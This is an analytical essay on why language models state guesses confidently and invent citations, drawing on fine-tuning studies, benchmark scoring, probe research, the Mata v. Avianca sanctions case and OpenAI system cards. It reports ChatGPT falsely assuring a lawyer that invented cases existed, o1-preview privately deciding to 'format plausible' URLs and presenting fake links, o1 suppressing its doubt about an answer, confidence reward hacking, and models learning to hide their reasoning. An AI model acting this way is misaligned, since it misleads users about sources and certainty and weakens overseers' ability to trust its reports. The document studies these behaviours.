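Leo Gao makes this argument in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Someone who writes in an obituary that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has probably asked her family, and has no reason to hedge. A model that has learned to write obituaries but knows nothing about her can only average over what the writer might have known:

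P(text) = Σ P(text | h) × P(h), where each h is a possible birthplace

Drawing a text from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a birthplace and then writing as if you knew it was right. For example, the model picks Portland with a probability of 0.09, but when it does, it states Portland as confidently as someone who knew the person's birthplace would.

Hedges in the training text reflect the writers' uncertainty rather than the model's, so they don't solve the problem. If three obituaries in 100 say that the birthplace is uncertain, a perfect imitator will call the birthplace uncertain for 3% of the people it doesn't know, although it is guessing about all of them. A model that knows more than the writers will sound less sure than it should. Gao expected this mismatch to persist even in superhuman models, because imitation never rewards a model for fitting its tone to what it knows.

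### Example answers the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk covered by the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied similar reasoning to fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example that gives the film's genre teaches it to give answers it knows. If it never learned that the spin-off about Han Solo is called *Solo*, an example that gives that title teaches it to answer without knowing.

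Correct answers can therefore teach a model to make things up. The people who write the answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more because of this.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model learns from unfamiliar examples. They reasoned that a model that can't work out the right answers to these examples can still reduce its training error by learning the response that fits them best as a group. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C, in equal numbers. On new questions, the model's probabilities for B and C got closer to one half each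 as the subject became less familiar.

They then trained three versions of the model on trivia. The first learned only from correct answers, and gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. For the second, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it said that more often on unfamiliar questions. The third learned from just as many "I don't know" examples, but the researchers hadn't matched them to unfamiliar questions, and its responses didn't vary with familiarity.

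In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked whether learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones. They counted a fact as unknown to Google's PaLM 2-S if the model never gave the right answer in 17 attempts at each of ten differently worded prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

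The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked. If they continued for 50 passes through the examples, accuracy fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. In the worst case, where every example was unknown, the longer training cut accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the original model had reliably answered correctly.

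With half the examples unknown, the model answered all the test questions and got 43% right. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" cut its wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. It got about 36% right and declined the other 41%.

Gekhman and his co-authors attributed the harm to a learned habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had suggested. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a different cause. They taught a small Qwen model about invented places. Some had names made from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds give a model equal practice at answering without knowledge, so if a general habit of doing so caused the harm, both should do similar harm.

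Training a model on a million facts about places with realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while a million facts about places with coded names reduced it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 and 2.1 points, and names that mixed real fragments with code caused losses in between. Kaplan and his co-authors conclude that similar names interfere with each other in the model's memory, so a model that learns Bergadena is in Greece becomes more likely to put Milan there too. In a separate test on real facts, they cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising changes to the model's output distribution while it learned.

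This counts against Schulman's explanation of why models forget, but much less against his explanation of why they bluff. Kaplan and his co-authors measured only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Schulman was also concerned about questions the model could never answer, and Kang's trivia results support him there. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the two causes, which have different implications for sincerity. A model that has come to give "Greece" a high probability for Milan has something like a false memory, while one that has learned to answer whether or not it knows is guessing.

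*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes more direct evidence from Shi and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning damaged models' ability to say "I don't know", although probes could still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Even probes trained on the original model and applied unchanged could do this, so the internal signal had survived fine-tuning.

### Scores that reward guessing

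After imitation, developers usually train a model with rewards. Kalai and colleagues think guessing persists largely because of how developers score answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. "I don't know" earns nothing, so even "Portland", at 0.09, scores better on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way, and one gave partial credit for "I don't know".

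They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Their paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) An answer is then worth 4p − 3:

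| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.09 | −2.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy. But if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost three, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer model −56.

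Kang and colleagues showed that a single number in the reward can determine whether a model guesses. They trained Llama 2 with a reward of two points for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored minus three, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When it scored zero, the model learned to decline them, because answering then scored better on average only if the chance of being right was above 0.6.

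These results explain why models answer at all, but they don't explain as well why the answers sound so sure. A grader that checks only the city might give "Possibly Portland" the same full marks as "Portland". The confident tone probably comes more from rewards based on people's approval, which Schulman described as depending on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Kalai and his co-authors accept that a benchmark doesn't itself cause hallucinations, but it gives developers a reason to build models that guess.

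Developers can train a model to answer or decline according to a threshold in the prompt, using a method described in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues had failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. To adjust its cut-off, a model needs something that comes in degrees, as confidence does, rather than a simple division between known and unknown.

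Rewarding a model for its stated confidence can encourage overconfidence or even wrong answers. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c, gaining c points if it is right and losing c if it is wrong. Its average score is c(2p − 1), so a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming 100%. If it instead loses (1 − c)² when right and c² when wrong, it does best by stating c = p. But it could also lose nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses such problems under the name "confidence reward hacking" and proves that rewards based on Kalai and his co-authors' penalties can encourage accuracy and calibration together.

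### How rewards change the probabilities

Post-training can change a model's probabilities as well as its wording. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before reward training, but much less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model and the plots cover only multiple-choice questions, but there is a general reason to expect the change.

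Training on text prediction favours calibrated probabilities, because a badly calibrated model could predict better just by rescaling them, but rewarding right answers doesn't. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to Leipzig, 0.35 to Dresden and 0.20 to Halle as the birthplace of a minor composer, and these are the true chances. If the model draws its answer from those probabilities, it will be right 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 36.5% of the time. If it always answers Leipzig, it will be right 45% of the time. Reward training therefore pushes the probability of "Leipzig" towards 1, even though the model has learned nothing new about the composer.

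After that, someone who looked only at the output distribution would see a firm belief and might call a wrong answer a sincere error, even though the activations could still contain doubt. *Honesty Is a Race* reports a case in which reward training made models give the same verdict every time, but a probe fixed beforehand could read the internal state.

A model's stated confidence can similarly differ from the confidence its activations indicate. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), reasoning models often stated far too much confidence in their factual answers, while a probe of their activations just before the answer gave much better calibrated estimates. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to state the probe's estimate. For Qwen3-14B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those in training, and from 0.542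 to 0.113 on other kinds. The model could evidently learn to state something close to the probe's estimate, but it hadn't learned to do so during ordinary post-training.

### Using probe readings as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, to correct itself. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

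The researchers had Gemma write long answers on subjects such as law and biology. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the factual claims and checked them on the web. They used the results to train probes on Gemma's activations. One probe finds claims as Gemma writes, and another flags the ones that are probably false. Gemma then reviews each flagged claim in a separate prompt and keeps, retracts or corrects it.

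Further probes score the retraction or correction, and the score becomes part of Gemma's reward. During training, these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma can't raise its score by disguising its own activations.

The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the improvement depended on components around the model. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer accounted for 35 percentage points, because Gemma made fewer errors in the text that followed. The claims they fixed accounted for another 13. Only the remaining 10 points came from Gemma hallucinating less on its own. Its unaided answers contained about as many factual claims as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply learned to say less.

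One comparison suggests that Gemma had information it couldn't express. For each flagged claim, the researchers sampled 256 retractions and corrections from the model before this training. They then chose among them either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate each one from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's fact-checks, while Gemma had no training in giving ratings, which may explain part of the gap.

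Prasad and colleagues showed that a developer can connect an internal signal to a model's output. But the connection mostly relied on a separate monitor that detected problems and prompted Gemma to reconsider, rather than on Gemma learning to express doubt itself. The monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and Gemma still handled 42% of those badly.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* suggests several reasons why Gemma didn't already use the signal. The model may not have been confident that the task called for facts, since people also ask models to write fiction. Earlier post-training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the model that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that state it.

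### Who misrepresents what

If training made a model sound confident regardless of its internal state, the answer "Portland" could be a misreport of the model's uncertainty, a habit of speech that doesn't indicate how certain the model is, or a misrepresentation by the company that trained it.

The argument for calling the confident tone the model's misreport is that the origin of a habit doesn't change what a sentence conveys, just as a student who bluffs because exams reward it is still bluffing. This is most convincing when the same doubt can make the model decline in another setting, because the flat answer then leaves out doubt the model could have expressed. That seems to happen in experiments that change a model's confidence and give it an easy way to decline. The argument is less convincing if the doubt doesn't affect the model's wording in any setting.

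If a model always sounds equally confident, its tone may carry no information about how certain it is, just as a light left on day and night doesn't show whether anyone is home. In that case, the confident tone isn't a lie when the answer is wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a model whose activations clearly registered that its input was corrupted, but whose stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

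A model can say "I don't know" out of habit or as a report of what it knows, depending on its training examples. Two of Kang's trivia models learned the phrase from equal numbers of examples, but only the one whose examples matched gaps in its own knowledge used it in a way that indicated what it knew.

Many current assistants decline some questions, so a flat tone when they do answer carries some information. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, o4-mini almost never declined and was right in 24% of the answers it gave, while a newer model declined more than half the questions and was right in 46% of its answers. A flat answer from the newer model is therefore better evidence that the answer is right, but it still exaggerates, because 46% is far below the confidence that readers usually take from a flat statement.

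Developers are the easiest to hold responsible because they undoubtedly have intentions. A developer chooses the training examples and rewards, can measure how often unhedged answers are wrong, and knows that people trust such answers. If it releases the model anyway, it resembles a firm that trains its sales staff to answer every question with "definitely". Customers get a false impression whether or not the staff believe what they say. Yona and colleagues write that companies are often unwilling to give up right answers to avoid errors, which suggests that the decision to let models keep guessing is partly commercial. Even if the developer is responsible, the model could also be misreporting its uncertainty.

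Developers could reply that nobody chose the tone. It comes partly from the training text and partly from benchmarks used across the industry, on which a more cautious model would score worse than its rivals. OpenAI also says in its published guidelines for its models that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. But having said this, the company has less excuse for overconfidence that it has a way to reduce. The reply works better for errors that the model barely detects, such as false associations. Training models to decline to answer has done little to fix these. Developers can warn users that such errors happen, but they can't yet make a model's wording show where the errors are.

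## Invented legal and academic citations as a test of sincerity

Invented citations are harder to excuse than a wrong birthplace. A model that says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has at least given the right kind of answer, since she was born somewhere. A reference to a court case or a scientific paper combines names, a title, a year, a volume and page numbers, which must all belong to the same source. Anyone can look it up, and as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, "A cited reference exists or it does not." People also rarely offer citations as guesses, and giving one implies that the source exists and that the speaker has seen some record of it.

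The more details a guessed reference contains, the less confident the guesser can reasonably be in the whole. Suppose a model pieces a reference together from eight details and is 90% sure of each. If the details were independent, the chance of getting all eight right would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Someone who remembers the paper can be much surer than that, because they recall the details together. A model without that memory should be unsure of the whole reference even if it is fairly sure of every part.

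### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses, or "tolls," the deadline. He turned to ChatGPT, and later gave the court a record of his prompts. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what the prompts produced.

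Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. It replied with general remarks, said the answer depended on the country, and then said that bankruptcy does pause it. It cited no cases. Schwartz asked for case law, then for "specific holdings", then for "more cases", and each time ChatGPT made some up.

One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. Two of the three judges named sat on that court, but the third sat on a different one. The docket number and the page in the official reports belonged to other cases. The opinion first described a claim for the wrongful death of George Varghese, then Anish Varghese's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. It cited other cases that didn't exist, as well as *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which shares its name with a real Supreme Court decision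 on another subject.

So ChatGPT drew on some stored information about judges, courts and case names, and presented it in the same style as the parts it invented. Academic references can also mix real and invented details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes an invented reference with a real title and the correct venue. Every listed author is wrong, but all of them are prominent in the field.

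The best-guess defence works badly for invented citations. Mandelkern and Dorst's speakers give the most likely answer to a question that has a right answer, such as who will win a lottery. Schwartz's request may have had no right answer, since Avianca's lawyers said he had cited no existing authority for his argument. Even if a supporting case existed, "Varghese" was no more likely to be its name than thousands of others.

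### What the model's assurance shows

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the cases were real and available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Most people would say that a witness who invented a document and then swore it was in the archives had lied twice, but the model could have given its second answer without detecting that the first was invented. If the name, court and quotations were already in the conversation, the most likely continuation was one that agreed with them, much as GPT-4 gave explanations that supported its wrong answers about prime numbers. A model may also tend to answer "yes", as Gemma 2 did when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a made-up basketball player.

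The assurance therefore reveals little about the model's state when it invented *Varghese*. A model could have given it because it had a firm false memory, because it was bluffing, or because it was merely continuing the text. A better test would have been to ask about *Varghese* several times in new conversations that didn't contain the invented opinion. If the model had consistently denied that the case existed, it would have contradicted what it told Schwartz.

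The second answer is still a worse report of uncertainty than the first. Schwartz had asked whether he could rely on the cases, so nobody could excuse the reply as a guess on a quiz. It also said he would find them in two databases, though there is no sign that ChatGPT had searched either.

Schwartz gave the court two accounts of this exchange. In his first affidavit, he suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. In the second, he said he had already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply confirmed the chatbot was answering "without regard for the truth", a phrase close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Castel found that the shifting explanations undermined Schwartz's credibility, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the filing, and their firm.

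Castel's ruling on bad faith concerned only the lawyers, but the standard he used also fits a speaker who half-knows something. Under it, a person can count as knowing something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoid confirming it, but not if they are only negligent, foolish or mistaken. Schwartz met the standard because he had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept quiet about that when he submitted the supposed opinion to the court.

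To meet this standard, a model would need an internal state indicating that the case was probably fake, and it would have to have passed up a chance to check. ChatGPT's replies to Schwartz can't establish either condition.

### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It is mostly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it misses filings that nobody caught. It had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him on 23 November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Most of the cases involve people representing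 themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Counts for academic papers are much larger. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They counted only the rise in references that couldn't be matched to a real title, because formatting problems or gaps in the databases had left some unmatched even before chatbots became common. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. In August, the share of invented references ranged from 0.21% in biology preprints to 1.91% in a collection covering mainly social science and law.

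Biomedical journals show a similar rise in fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit by Topaz and colleagues, which found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Such counts depend heavily on the method. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 50 recent surveys of research on language models. The first version of the study put the rate of fabricated references at 17%. When the researchers redid the work from the surveys' source files, they found a rate of about 0.14%.

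These counts don't measure what a model registered when it produced a reference. But Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were spread thinly across many papers that each cited mostly real ones. They think models suggest a mixture of real and invented references, and authors copy some of them without checking. If so, both kinds come out in the same format, and a reader can't tell which is which, as with "Honolulu" and "Portland".

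The same study found that real authors named on invented papers tended to be well known, with 69% more publications than authors in comparable real references. This looks like the false association between Obama and Chicago. A model might be fairly confident in a famous name that often appears alongside the topic but have almost no basis for the title or page numbers.

In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary whose authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the index numbers of biomedical papers, into formatted references. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese article on retractions, that most of the references couldn't be found in public databases. The authors had already chosen their sources, so Copilot didn't need to guess at any. Its output implied that the sources existed and that it had looked up each number.

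### Asking who wrote the paper

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could identify references they had invented. The researchers took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions to see whether the answers agree.

They chose 200 computer science topics at random and asked each of six models for five existing titles per topic. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact phrase found nothing. To check this method, four experts labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The worst of the six, a Llama 2 model, invented 76.7%.

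The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways:

- *Directly*: they asked ten times whether the title existed, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.
- *Indirectly*: they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote it. The model then rated how far the lists of authors overlapped.

In one illustration, a model says yes when asked whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. When asked who wrote it, the model names Ran Gelles and two others in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Asking who wrote the paper therefore exposes an invention that the yes-or-no question misses.

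For GPT-4, the two methods were about equally good at separating real titles from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the author question and 0.89 for the best direct question. The author question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither method was effective for the three weakest models. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is inventing references, and that part of the problem may lie in how models generate text rather than in what they learn. The result for direct questions supports this more strongly. Asked for existing titles, GPT-4 invented nearly half of those it listed, but its later answers often revealed which ones were invented. It could evidently report some doubt that it had left out of the original list. But it may have formed that doubt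 only when it reread the title, a possibility with any rating given afterwards.

Asking a model who wrote a cited work, like measuring semantic entropy, requires several answers, and it tests something slightly different from whether the model invented the title. A model can recall a real paper without recalling who wrote it, and it can also name the same authors repeatedly for a paper that doesn't exist. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

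That error is much closer to an honest mistake than *Varghese*. A person who remembered the right authors but added three words to the title would seem to have misremembered the book. In other cases, matching answers may only reflect a habit. Life.ru's *1655 статей от имени ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on research from Samsung and the University of Warsaw, describes models that keep inventing the same scientists' names. If this is common, matching answers about an author are weaker evidence that the author, or any memory of one, exists.

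All six models are long out of date, so their rates of invention are no guide to current systems.

### Reasoning that admits to invention

The strongest evidence that models sometimes knowingly invent citations comes from the reasoning that some models write out before answering. For its safety report on o1-preview, one of the first such models, OpenAI (2024) had another model, GPT-4o, check o1-preview's reasoning and answers to 102,443 artificial prompts for deception. GPT-4o flagged 811 responses, and OpenAI classed 389 of them, or 0.38% of the total, as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the reasoning contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was incorrect. Most occurred when a prompt asked for articles, websites or books that the model couldn't easily check without searching the internet.

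In one example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asks for more references. The model writes in its reasoning that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then gives the user twelve references with links and summaries, without mentioning this. OpenAI describes the links as fake.

In the card for the finished o1 model, published in December, OpenAI (2024) reported only 43 intentional hallucinations among the same number of responses, or 0.04%. One of its examples is a list of papers about X-ray equipment, starting with a 2018 article by Souza and Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, with volume and page numbers. OpenAI searched briefly for the article and couldn't find it. According to OpenAI, the reasoning suggests that the model knew it couldn't find or make up references. The printed extract includes only a plan to provide references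 on the topics discussed, so it doesn't show this.

Both percentages are shares of all responses, including those to prompts that had nothing to do with references, so they don't measure how often invented citations are intentional. The detector adds more uncertainty. OpenAI measured its accuracy at 92% on a small set of examples. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of harmless responses in the main test, it would have produced about 8,000 false alarms, but it flagged only 811 responses in total, so its false-alarm rate must have been far lower. Even a rate of 0.4% would account for half of the flagged responses.

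The fall from 389 to 43 is also hard to interpret, because the later model may have invented fewer references or it may have written down its awareness less often.

The September card has a category, "overconfident answers", that almost exactly fits the definition of misreported uncertainty. In one case, a user asks for a word that matches six obscure clues. In its reasoning, the model settles on "Magic", notes that it can't be sure, suggests telling the user to check the word, and considers "Battle" and "Hope". Its answer then states that the word is "Magic" and explains why, without mentioning any doubt. OpenAI found only 18 such cases, though a detector designed to find deception might well have missed many more.

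### How far to trust written reasoning

The post *why is o1 so deceptive*, on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the brownie answer was deceptive because the model knew the user wanted real references, in the sense that it would have said so if asked. A commenter replies that the recipe site in the first link is real and has many brownie recipes, and that GPT-4o treated the link as real when asked about it. The commenter also adds links to a personal website by relying on models to supply them without looking them up. On this reading, "plausible" could have meant "probably right".

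But the user had no way to tell that the web address was a guess, even if it was a good one. The reply is a better defence against the charge of lying than against the charge of misreporting uncertainty.

Written reasoning does have one advantage over a probe, because the model processes that reasoning as it writes the answer. The sentence about web addresses was part of the text o1-preview was continuing, so the model at least had access to the information.

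It's less clear that the sentence described what the model registered about those particular links. It may have been a standard remark about what chatbots can do. OpenAI calls it an open question whether written reasoning accurately reflects a model's thinking. Its later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, so an admission of invention could itself be inaccurate.

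Reasoning that contains no admission isn't good evidence of sincerity either. The same model card mentions OpenAI's finding that models trained directly not to have "bad thoughts" can learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

Researchers could test whether the admission affected the answer by deleting the sentence about web addresses from the reasoning, or replacing it with a claim that the model had checked every link, and then having the model write its answer again. If the links and their wording stayed the same, the admission probably had no effect. If the model became more likely to list links, its doubt must have made it less likely to list them before.

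### One citation under the competing views

Suppose the article by Souza and Santos doesn't exist. On the honest-mistake view, the model misremembered a real paper on X-ray optics, or had come to associate those names with the subject. On the misreporting view, the model had little to support the reference and gave no sign of that. If sincerity doesn't apply to models, the model produced the kind of text that follows a request for papers. The table lists what researchers could observe and which view each observation would support.

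| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The reference has exact volume and page numbers | No view in particular, since real references have them too |
| Later in the same conversation, the model insists that the paper is real | No view in particular |
| In new conversations, it always names the same authors for the title | An honest mistake, or a habit |
| In new conversations, it names different authors each time | Misreported uncertainty, at least about the authors |
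| In new conversations, it consistently denies that the paper exists | Misreported uncertainty that the model can express |
| Its reasoning plans to invent a reference, and changing the plan changes the answer | Knowing invention |

The court record in *Mata* provides only the first two kinds of evidence, so it can't settle whether ChatGPT was sincere. Agrawal and colleagues provide the next three for large groups of titles, and their results vary from one title to another. OpenAI's examples include reasoning that contains a plan to invent something, but OpenAI doesn't report changing the plan to see what would happen.

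People who think sincerity doesn't apply to models could accept any of these results, because a character can misremember, bluff or deceive within a story. An interpretationist would look at how the model treats the reference when something depends on it. For example, a model with a search tool could look up Souza and Santos before using their results to set up an X-ray machine. If it routinely checked its invented references in such cases, but not its real ones, it would be acting on a doubt it had left out of the list.
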